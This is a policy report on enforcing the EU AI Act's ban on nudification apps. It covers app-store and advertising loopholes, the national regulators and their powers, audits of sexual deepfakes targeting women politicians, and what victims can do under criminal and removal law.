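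The adverts returned a year later, this time leading to the app stores. The Journal's *Multiple apps encouraging Irish users to swap women's faces onto pornographic images* describes Facebook adverts in January 2026 for at least 16 apps on Google Play and the App Store. The store listings presented them as photo transformation tools, with no hint of pornography. Almost all the apps showed pornographic content as soon as someone opened them. Some suggested that users put a face into an existing hardcore video or "make someone undress".

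Most of the apps on Google Play had age ratings for children, some as low as three, and Apple rated one app suitable from age four. 송 (2026) writes in the Korean news report *애플·구글 앱장터서 부모 통제 켠 13세 계정이 누디파이 앱 135개 내려받았다* that these ratings depend on what developers declare about their own apps.

Meta deactivated the adverts after The Journal reported them and said it would keep investing in tools to remove such content. Google did not answer questions about its policies or how it checks age ratings. The Journal also cited Indicator's count of more than 4,000 adverts for these apps on Meta's platforms since the start of December 2025. That is fewer than the earlier figure for Ireland alone, but the counting methods differed, so the two figures do not show a decline. Some of the apps also seemed to be scams, so the number of adverts overstates the number of working nudifiers.

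### How many apps the stores still offered in 2026

The most detailed recent count comes from *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog. The group set up four test accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. In October 2026 it reported that the accounts had access to 135 nudify apps, which together had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The accounts could download dozens of these apps with or without parental controls.

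The test accounts behind those totals were American. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally included apps that could add a bikini or lingerie but did not necessarily produce nudity. The EU ban would not cover those bikini pictures. The downloads average about 41 million per app, so a few very popular products with many other uses probably account for most of them.

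Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) reports that apps whose makers promoted them in Meta adverts as generators of non-consensual sexual images had earned over $100 million. This narrower total is under 3% of the larger figure, but it is better evidence of what people pay for apps sold mainly to undress others.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, attributes the $3.9 billion to Apple and Google, but the Tech Transparency Project reported it as the apps' revenue. The stores usually keep a commission of 15% to 30%, so if the figure covers everything customers paid, the companies' share would be roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Sherman, who directs campaigns at the feminist organisation UltraViolet Action, is still right that the stores profit from apps that their own rules prohibit.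 She also cites a WIRED investigation, published in early November, that found a network of over 400 apps capable of producing such deepfakes.

### Why the stores' own rules have not been enough

Apple and Google review apps before admitting them, but Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues say developers commonly get around this by having a harmless photo editor approved and then adding the undressing feature in an update. In letters of 18 November, the senators questioned whether the companies can monitor apps after approval and identify repeat offenders.

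The stores have responded to pressure. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). A day after Tate's report, Pal (2026) wrote in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple had removed several. Such letters are easy to act on because they name the apps, but they do much less about apps that nobody has named. Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project's test accounts could still find 135.

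After that investigation, Apple tightened its guidelines and Google suspended apps, 송 reports. Apple's new wording explicitly bans nudifiers disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman notes that Apple's older policies already technically prohibited them, so the change will matter only if Apple also checks more thoroughly.

The Tech Transparency Project found that apps kept working on its test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores, so even a prompt removal stops only new customers. The Commission asked how the companies prevent downloads, but it would be just as useful to know whether they can disable an illegal app that people have already installed, and whether they stop collecting its subscription payments.

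### The proposal for duties along the supply chain

Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU should regulate "upstream", before an image exists. They propose due-diligence duties that would make app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve without waiting for a complaint. They also argue that the ban should cover "gateway" sites, which show a named person's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. Such a site can bring customers to a nudifier without making any images itself.

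Due diligence would differ between companies. An app store might have to test photo editors again after each major update. A payment company could check what a new customer sells, and a registrar could verify who is buying a domain name. The proposal's list doesn't mention companies that sell adverts, but they might have to refuse advertisers whose links they have already blocked.

Shultz and colleagues suggest two legal routes. One is the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law against manipulative design and unfair marketing online. The other is "failure to prevent" liability, which Britain introduced for bribery and later extended to facilitating tax evasion and to fraud. In Britain, a company is liable when someone acting for it commits the offence, unless the company had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it.

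Today the person who reports a nudifier has to show that it is illegal. Under a failure-to-prevent rule, the company would instead have to show that it had taken sensible precautions. Meta would have had trouble doing so in the Irish case, where the same links kept returning.

But the British offences do not fully fit nudifiers. They cover the acts of employees, agents and others who act on a company's behalf, whereas a nudifier is a customer of its payment provider. A company can train and dismiss its own sales staff, but it knows much less about the thousands of businesses that use its services. An EU version would have to make companies liable for what their customers do, which is a considerably larger step than copying a British law.

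The Digital Fairness Act has a different weakness, because consumer law mainly protects buyers. The buyer of a nudifier is usually the person who wants the fake nude, not the woman in the photo. The Act could still restrict how companies advertise and sell nudifiers, but lawmakers would have to add protection for people who are not customers. Parliament and the Council would also have to approve the Act, so any new duties are probably years away.

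Registrars can only disable a whole domain, so they could harm more lawful activity than card companies do when they drop lawful adult businesses. Disabling a site because one person misused its image editor would also take down its thousands of other pages. The Digital Services Act forbids general obligations to monitor what users store or send, so a host's duty would have to be limited to particular customers or known illegal services.

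These objections are weaker for app stores and companies that sell adverts. They already review what they publish, they can remove one app or advert without affecting the rest, and they earn money from each sale. It would be reasonable to begin with them and ask less of registrars and hosts.

Payment companies fall somewhere in between. According to Sherman, 47 American state and territory attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in August 2025 asking for decisive action against such material. The letter creates no legal duty, but it at least raises the issue with the companies that handle the money. In the EU, a duty limited to nudifiers already ruled illegal would work only if national regulators were ready to make those rulings.

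## National regulators and websites run from abroad

A payment company can drop a nudifier because of an official ruling. For most nudifiers, that ruling would come from a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act in its own member state. The Commission's AI Office coordinates these authorities and supervises some AI systems itself.

### Which cases go to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act, which now makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The regulation makes exceptions for some systems, such as AI in medical devices or critical infrastructure,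 but these hardly matter for nudifiers. National authorities handle all other systems.

Grok falls into the second group because it is part of X. It appears to belong to the first as well, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, so the AI Office would also be responsible for Grok's separate app. The AI Office has sole responsibility for deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. If a gossip site used Grok to make a fake nude of an actress, the AI Office would examine xAI's safeguards, and a national authority would deal with the site.

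Köver writes that national authorities, rather than the Commission, supervise prohibited practices. That is true of most nudifiers but not of Grok, and probably not of ChatGPT or Gemini, which also run on their makers' own models.

A small firm in Cologne that builds a photo editor on Alibaba's Qwen would answer to the German regulator. If the firm trained its own general-purpose image model, it would answer to the AI Office instead, however few customers it had. Jurisdiction depends on who made the model and where the product runs, so it doesn't always reflect how much harm the product does.

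National authorities will mostly be responsible for anonymous offshore sites. At least two of the ten sites in the first-day test seem to use Qwen, a model made by another company, and a model that can only undress people would hardly count as general-purpose. Each authority is responsible for its own country's market, so all 27 could open a case against a site that is available everywhere, or each could wait for another to act first.

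National authorities can't act against xAI themselves. If they suspect a breach, they can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That is a long time when users can make millions of images in days. But the AI Office can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint from the public.

### Germany

The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, became Germany's main AI regulator on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities but four months before the ban took effect. The implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the agency responsible unless the law names another authority. This default is useful for regulating nudifiers, which don't belong to any traditional regulated sector.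 An exception that might occasionally matter is that state authorities supervise media companies that use AI for journalism or advertising.

Bundesnetzagentur (2026) promises to monitor prohibited practices within its areas of responsibility and to receive complaints about any breach of the AI Act. Its announcement doesn't mention nudifiers, and much of it is about helping companies, through an advice desk and a controlled environment where small firms can test their products. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, calls it "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". This approach is sensible for start-ups with compliance questions, but it won't help much against sites that hide their owners.

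Köver cites a report in the newspaper Tagesspiegel that the agency has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. The new staff must also cover AI in workplaces, schools and critical infrastructure, so perhaps only a few will work on nudifiers. Still, Germany had a regulator, a complaints office and a law on fines in place when the ban began, while several other countries did not have all three.

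### Ireland

Ireland named its first authorities before the August 2025 deadline, in the Government of Ireland's *SI No 366 of 2025 European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). It added seven more in September, when Euronews reported that the government considered Ireland one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the Act.

That readiness looked less complete a year later. The government approved and published its Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill only in August 2026, according to Anglo Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill had become law by 2 December, or whether the authorities had hired the staff they needed.

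It is also unclear which Irish body would handle a nudifier. Ireland has divided the work among 15 authorities, an approach that an August editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called "spreading the burden widely". The list in Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, includes the central bank, the railway regulator and the Marine Survey Office. Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, seems the natural choice because it already deals with harmful material online and helped the Commission prepare the Grok investigation. The Data Protection Commission could also be responsible, since a photo of an identifiable woman is personal data. The consumer protection authority is a third possibility, because the ban is product regulation.

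Specialist regulators know their own industries, which helps when the AI system is part of a medical device or a bank's lending software, but nudifiers don't belong to an industry like these. A victim in Cork shouldn't have to work out which of 15 offices is responsible. A single complaints desk like Germany's would solve much of that problem, even if the offices stayed separate.

Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but the AI Office supervises the chatbots they build on their own models and the AI in their very large platforms. Ireland will mainly handle smaller providers and the offshore sites that its residents use, so its readiness matters less than the presence of these companies suggests.

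### How many countries have named their authorities

The available counts disagree, partly because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's public list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. Three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still awaiting a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A contact point links a country to the AI Office and to other member states' authorities (Bundesnetzagentur, *Single Point of Contact*). A listing therefore gives other authorities someone to contact, but doesn't show that the country has inspectors.

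artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, counted more broadly. On 17 June, nine countries had named both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires, 12 had made some progress and six had named none. One of the two kinds, the notifying authority, approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems and has no role in the ban. Some of the 12 countries may therefore already have had the regulator that matters for nudifiers.

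By September, only Bulgaria and Iceland still had no defined structure for enforcing the Act, according to *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), which maps the authorities of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Cabas Arráiz found that national laws and decrees named several authorities not yet on the Commission's lists, so a blank entry on those lists doesn't necessarily mean that a country has no regulator.

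The law firm CMS reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that every member state complied with the duty to notify its authorities. Cabas Arráiz counted only 41 market surveillance authorities, so the 2,000 presumably includes the many offices that already inspect toys, lifts and other products. The figure is therefore a poor guide to who would act against a nudifier.

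Naming a regulator is also not enough to enforce the ban. Cabas Arráiz lists a central authority for both Belgium and Austria, but in late November 81 members of the European Parliament said that these two countries and a third still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Both accounts can be right, since a government can choose an agency before parliament gives it powers, staff or rules on fines. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had yet to name a national supervisor and that people there had nowhere to complain.

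In recital 40 of the Omnibus, EU lawmakers cited these delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems by more than a year. Yet the same law made the nudifier ban apply after about four months, although most of its enforcement depends on those authorities. The urgency was understandable after the Grok scandal, but the short deadline made a slow start to enforcement likely.

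### A complaint against an offshore site

Suppose a woman in Munich learns that a former colleague has used an anonymous website to make a fake nude of her. The site sells credits to customers in Germany, but its operator is somewhere outside the EU.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act. A woman whose photo a site has nudified can therefore complain, and so can a campaign group that has only tested the site. In Germany the complaint goes to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward it if another authority is responsible and tell the complainant where it went. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't give complainants a right to a decision by a particular date.

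Many of the regulator's investigative powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. Article 14 of that regulation lets authorities demand technical documents and information about who owns a website. They can also obtain products under a false identity, so an inspector could open an account and buy credits as a customer.

The European Commission's page on these authorities also mentions access to data sets and source code. But Article 74 of the AI Act grants that access for high-risk systems, and nudifiers belong to the separate category of prohibited systems. The regulator would probably have to rely on its general power to demand technical information. Lacking access to data sets and source code matters little for a site that advertises undressing, but more for a general image editor.

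An operator abroad can ignore a regulator's demands, and the regulator may not find an address to send them to. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but it doesn't require this of nudifier providers, because offering nudifiers is banned altogether.

**Ordering the operator to stop.** Under Article 79, the authority can order the operator to fix or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system on its national market and inform the Commission and the other member states. German law routes this notice through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, presumably because the institute already helps to monitor dangerous products. If neither the Commission nor any member state objects within 30 days (three months for most other breaches),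 the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate steps too.

Withdrawal is an awkward remedy for a website. Shops can stop selling a faulty toaster, but a website has no separate retailer, so withdrawing it depends on the operator, who may leave everything online.

The AI Act sets the maximum fines, and each member state adds its own rules for imposing them. Fines are hard to collect from an operator outside the EU, because the German authority can't easily seize a bank account there and foreign courts seldom enforce another state's administrative fines. If the operator is anonymous, the authority may not know whom to fine.

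The AI Act has no specific rule on blocking websites, so the best legal basis is Article 14 of the market surveillance regulation. When a product poses a serious risk and no other effective means are available, an authority can demand the removal of online content about it. If that fails, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. National law determines whether it can do this itself or needs a court.

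Blocking is worth trying against sites whose whole purpose is illegal, even though a block would not delete the site or the woman's picture. Users could get around it with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, and the operator could move to a new address. But more than half of the traffic to the biggest nudification sites comes from direct visits, so an operator who moved would probably lose some regular customers. A boy who decides on impulse to make a fake nude of a classmate may also give up when the page doesn't load.

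### Why enforcement could still work

The ban applies to offshore operators because Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU. A site that sells credits to Germans is clearly covered. Even if nobody can collect a fine, a formal decision against the site would make it harder for app stores, advertisers and hosts in Europe to keep doing business with it.

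Large companies have much more to lose because they have offices, customers and income in the EU. The AI Office can inspect their premises, order access to their systems and require them to preserve evidence. If a company ignores a decision, the AI Office can add penalty payments for each day of delay. The limit appears to be 5% of average daily turnover, which would be almost €1.4 million a day for a company with yearly turnover of €10 billion. A company can also offer binding commitments to end a case, such as a commitment to switch off intimate edits of real people.

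Against a company like xAI, that could prevent more harm than closing the nine undressing sites that NewsIreland.EU reported as still online.

The AI Office still needs enough people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's evaluation unit, whose work includes the most advanced AI models, had 36 staff. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't specify a number. By October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

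National authorities can make better use of limited staff by dividing the sites among themselves. A prohibition in one country obliges the others to follow unless somebody objects, so the 27 regulators don't each need to investigate the same website. Germany, which has a central complaints office and new posts, would be a good country to bring the first case.

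## Deepfakes of women politicians and what victims can do

Even if regulators closed every nudification site, existing images would still circulate on other websites and in private chats. The best figures on who is targeted are for politicians, because researchers can search for every member of a parliament by name but have no complete list of schoolgirls or office workers.

Most of these figures come from Shultz, who also co-wrote the first-day test of ten websites. He published two audits for Agora Digitale Transformation: one of the EU's national parliaments in September 2026 and, with three colleagues, one of the European Parliament in October. Much of the evidence on nudifiers and their targets therefore depends on one researcher's methods, so it would be useful if somebody else repeated the searches.

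### The audit of national parliaments

For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of parliament from all 27 EU countries, about 94% of those sitting in the lower or only chamber. He used Google's custom search tool, limited to 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women in public life. He recorded what kind of page each result pointed to but did not download any images.

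The search found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After adjusting for age, migration background, seniority, political orientation and national law, Shultz put the odds for women at 33 times those for men. The unadjusted ratio is similar, so differences in age or seniority can't explain much of the gap. Saliou (2026) points out in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* that men hold more than twice as many seats as women, which makes nine a strikingly low number.

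Shultz also searched for 100 invented names to see whether the method produced false results. Seven matched real adult performers, and the rest returned nothing. That is almost exactly the rate he found for women in parliament, so his figures depend on how well he excluded namesakes. This is easy when a page shows a politician's portrait, but harder when only a line in a search index remains.

Among women, deepfakes targeted cabinet ministers and party leaders considerably more than their junior colleagues. Shultz sees this as a penalty women face for succeeding in politics. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records for pages he could no longer find.

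### The audit of the European Parliament

In late September, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That is more than double the rate for national parliaments, but this search covered 40 more websites, so the difference doesn't prove that members of the European Parliament attract more abuse.

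The phrase "depicted in or associated with" combines very different findings:

| What the search found | Members | What the nudifier ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 | The tool that made it, but not the website hosting it |
| A "gateway" page that links the member's portrait or biography to an AI tool | 22 | The tool, but probably not the page |
| Another live trace, such as a page under the member's name or a request in a forum | 11 | Nothing, unless the page offers a tool |
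| A search record whose page the researchers could no longer find | 37 | Nothing |
| A search record from a website that authorities had taken down | 26 | Nothing |

The numbers add up to 104 because many members fall into several categories. At most 30 members had a live image or a gateway page, so at least 20 of the 50 had neither.

Some news reports missed this. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, states that all 50 had appeared in fake pornographic images, but the audit confirmed this for only eight, all of them women. Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) explains that a politician can count as exposed even if no explicit deepfake of her is online.

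The same caution applies to the national figures. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that Shultz directly found fake sexual images or videos in 38 of the 147 cases, about a quarter.

The larger totals may include people who never appeared in a fake image. Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that some websites may use a politician's name only to attract visitors from search engines. The smaller totals undercount victims because the method can't detect images in private chats, on home computers or on websites missing from the list. The eight are therefore a minimum, while the 50 are best understood as members whose names these websites have used.

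### Gateway pages

Appearing on a gateway page harms a woman even if nobody has made an image of her yet, because a nudifier is only a few clicks away. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that some of the pages in the national audit also rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts.

Even if one operator runs both the page and the nudifier, the ban probably covers only the nudifier. If the nudifier were closed, the page's link to it would stop working, but the operator could link to another tool within minutes.

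Shultz and colleagues argue that gateway pages already violate EU data protection law, which forbids processing personal data without a legal basis. This is plausible, although newspapers and parliaments also lawfully publish politicians' portraits and biographies. Gateway pages differ in that they invite visitors to undress the person, so a rule against them would have to target the link to the nudifier. The larger problem is enforcement, because the operators are mostly anonymous or offshore and data protection authorities largely wait for a victim to complain.

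### Whether national deepfake laws make a difference

In the September audit, politicians from countries with specific laws against deepfakes were no less exposed than those from countries without them. Shultz concludes that legislation does not guarantee protection, and blames poor enforcement rather than the laws themselves.

The audit can't show that such laws fail, because it covers five days in July 2026 and some of the images may be older than the laws that now prohibit them. Italy, for example, created its offence only in October 2025. To measure a law's effect, researchers would need to count new images before and after it came into force, and ideally compare the change with that in a similar country that passed no law.

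Governments may also legislate because their politicians have already suffered this abuse. If a country started with twice the average number of deepfakes and its new law halved them, it would then have as many as an average country without a law, even though the law had worked well.

Another difficulty is that the laws cover only part of what the audit measured. Italy's offence applies to people who spread deepfakes, and the police act only after the victim complains. It was not written to remove gateway pages or old search records, which make up much of the exposure Shultz counted. An Italian law also does little to deter someone abroad who posts a fake of an Italian minister on an offshore website.

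An earlier study by the same researcher, Shultz, found the opposite. *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory that shares its main title with the later audit, gave preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Those in countries with explicit laws were "meaningfully less likely" to appear on the two dozen websites he searched, which he took as a sign that prohibition can deter. The audit deserves more weight because it is much larger, but a finding that reverses with a different sample is a weak basis for claiming either that laws work or that they don't.

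The audit doesn't test his explanation that enforcement is to blame, though he may well be right. Its statistical model included whether a country had a deepfake law, but not how many people the country had prosecuted.

There is better evidence that taking down websites helps. Shortly before the September audit came out, the Manhattan district attorney seized eight of the websites in it, and 19 politicians, or 13% of the total, were no longer exposed. Wannenmacher (2026) warns in *Deepfake-Seiten erfassen 147 nationale Abgeordnete in der EU* that such services can reappear at other addresses. Even so, the seizures probably did more for these politicians in a day than a long series of individual complaints would have.

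### What happened to Gráinne Seoige

Neither audit would have detected the pornographic deepfake of Gráinne Seoige, an Irish television presenter who stood for Fianna Fáil in Galway West in the 2024 general election. Someone used AI to make the image during the campaign, and it spread on WhatsApp, according to Elect Her's *Women politics and AI*.

The ban might have prevented the image if it had been in force, but it is unclear which tool the maker used. If it was a nudification website, offering it in Ireland would have been illegal, though the site might have stayed online anyway. If it was a general image generator, better safeguards might have blocked the request. If it was an open-weight model on the maker's own computer, it would still have worked.

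The maker's own liability under the AI Act would have depended on why they made the image. Someone acting privately is not a deployer, so the ban would not apply. A paid campaign worker who made it to damage a rival would probably be a deployer and so would have broken the law. An unpaid party volunteer is a harder case, because campaigning is hardly "personal" but not clearly professional.

The ban doesn't cover sharing, so it would have made no difference once people started forwarding the image. Seoige reported the image to the platform and went to the Gardaí, the Irish police. According to The Currency, an Irish business publication, she later told a parliamentary committee that the Gardaí could not force a person who had the image to say where it came from or who else had received it. She said the only option they could offer was to seek a court order for every phone that might contain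 it.

The AI Act gives the police no new powers over phones. A regulator could have demanded information from the nudifier's operator, but only if somebody already knew which nudifier had been used. Seoige started with only a picture on a stranger's phone. She eventually traced it herself by asking each person in turn who had sent it to them, a process she compared to "chasing after it on a tricycle" while the crime drove away in a Formula One car.

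For months afterwards, she wore a surgical mask when she went shopping. The Irish Times' *Deepfake Ireland on Virgin Media* (2026) reviews a documentary in which she revisited the experience almost two years later. If the ban had applied, a complaint might have led to a fine for the company behind the tool, but she would not have received the money.

The ban could therefore have helped Seoige only by preventing the image from being made. That would still have been very valuable, because every remedy she tried afterwards failed. Prevention also wouldn't have depended on a quick response, whereas an investigation that starts in the last weeks of a campaign will seldom finish before people vote.

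When the committee asked Seoige whether she would encourage another woman to run for office, she said she would tell her not to. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving politics. That figure covers all kinds of digital violence, so it doesn't show how many would leave because of sexual deepfakes alone. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, responded to the October audit by writing that the abuse makes women louder and more determined.

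### Making an image and sharing it

In January 2026 Patrick O'Donovan, Ireland's media minister, argued that users were responsible for these images, rather than platforms or tools. "It's a choice of a person to make these images," he said. The ban takes nearly the opposite approach by regulating the tools. The two could complement each other, but only if national criminal law covers the person who makes the image.

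According to *Bad robot* (Daly, 2026), a solicitor's review of the law as of February, Ireland's Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 makes it a crime to distribute an intimate image without the person's consent, or to threaten to do so. The definition of an intimate image is wide enough to include AI fakes. But the act refers to "recording" an image, not generating one, so it is unclear whether someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it commits an offence. Daly thinks this should be an offence.

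Irish law is much clearer on images of children. It prohibits producing child pornography, whether or not anyone shares it, and Daly writes that lawyers think this covers AI-generated material.

The people who forwarded Seoige's image were probably committing a crime under the 2020 act, which Irish prosecutors had used in almost 100 cases by 2023. Her difficulty was getting evidence, because nobody could make the recipients say who had sent it. A new offence of making deepfakes wouldn't have solved that by itself. A power to require anyone holding such an image to name its source might have, but many of the recipients had presumably forwarded it too, which would raise the question of how far the police may force people to incriminate themselves.

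Criminal law differs in other EU countries. Dutch law covers producing sexual images without consent, while Italy's new offence covers only spreading them. Germany was still preparing its penalties when the ban took effect, according to Wannenmacher's *Sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). Data protection law usually doesn't cover images made for private use, because it exempts purely personal or household activities, much as the AI Act does. A man who digitally undresses a colleague in a photo at home may therefore commit a crime in one member state but break no law in another.

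Directive (EU) 2024/1385, the EU's law on violence against women and domestic violence, should reduce these differences. It requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexual material so that it appears to show a real person, and then making it public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise threatening to do this to coerce someone. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put these rules into national law, more than six months after the ban on the tools took effect.

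The directive will not cover images that stay private, because the offence requires someone to make the image public. A large WhatsApp group might count as public, but a message to one friend probably would not. Countries may adopt stricter rules, and they would need to if they wanted to punish someone just for creating an image.

Making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even one that is never shared, would let the police act when a victim's friend finds the picture before anyone has posted it. Any image that exists can leak, and by then it is too late to stop the harm. One reasonable objection is that the police could seldom discover a fake that never left someone's phone without searching private devices. Many of the offenders might also be teenagers, but the penalties for young offenders could be light.

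### Removing an image

EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing a sexual deepfake. The Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts content to act "expeditiously" once it knows the material is illegal, which leaves room for argument about how quickly it must act. The directive on violence against women requires member states to ensure prompt removal, but doesn't specify a number of hours either. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom, which require removal within 48 hours.

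A fixed deadline for large platforms to remove images would be an improvement. A victim would know when she could complain to a regulator, and the platform couldn't leave her report in a queue for weeks. But companies might delete lawful pictures because they had too little time to check them, and people could report images they merely disliked to get them removed. A quick appeal process would limit that damage. For intimate images, it seems right to remove first and restore any lawful ones later, because taking down an illegal image after people have seen it doesn't make them forget it.

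A 48-hour removal deadline would have done little for Seoige. WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so the company can't search them for copies, and even if it deletes a reported message, people may already have saved the picture. Two days is also a long time near the end of an election campaign. Small offshore websites would probably ignore the deadline, as they ignore other rules.

Voluntary removal can work well, at least for images on ordinary websites. Daly reports that hotline.ie, the Irish service for reporting illegal content, got 93% of the intimate images reported to it taken down, according to its 2024 annual report. That figure doesn't include images that victims never found.

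Politicians may also get faster help than other women. After the American Sunlight Project, a research group where Shultz works, told members of the US Congress about fake images of them, websites removed almost all of the images. The group called this a "disparity of privilege" and said women without lawmakers' resources would be unlikely to get the same response, according to Black Belt News Network's *'Form of violence': Across globe, deepfake porn targets women politicians*.

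### Search results that remain after removal

A deepfake website can keep appearing in search results after it is taken down. More than a month after authorities seized CFAKE, a large deepfake website, Shultz still found 47 records from it in Google's index. In the second audit, nearly four months after the seizure, he and his colleagues still found results from CFAKE for ten members of the European Parliament.

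These records are probably less harmful than they sound. Tech Times UK notes that the researchers could find the 47 only with the custom search tool, not through an ordinary Google search. An employer or voter who typed in a woman's name would be unlikely to see them. But someone looking for such material may use better tools, and each surviving record is a reminder to the woman that the image existed.

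Victims can ask a search engine to delete results under data protection law, but only for one web address and one person at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically remove all results for a website once authorities have seized it. This would take little effort and carry little risk for lawful speech, since nobody can visit the pages. If a court later returned the website to its owner, the search engine could restore the results. The proposal would not affect websites that no authority has seized, which include most of those in the audits.

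Much of the work still falls on the victim. Wannenmacher, who runs the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama, advises people to note the web address, the search result and the time, without passing the image on. They should then report it separately to the website, its host, the search engine and any tool the page links to, because each company controls only its own part. They should also seek legal and psychological support if they need it. Since 2 December, anyone who knows which nudifier made the image can also complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act. A complaint won't remove the image from circulation, but it may prevent the site from making more.
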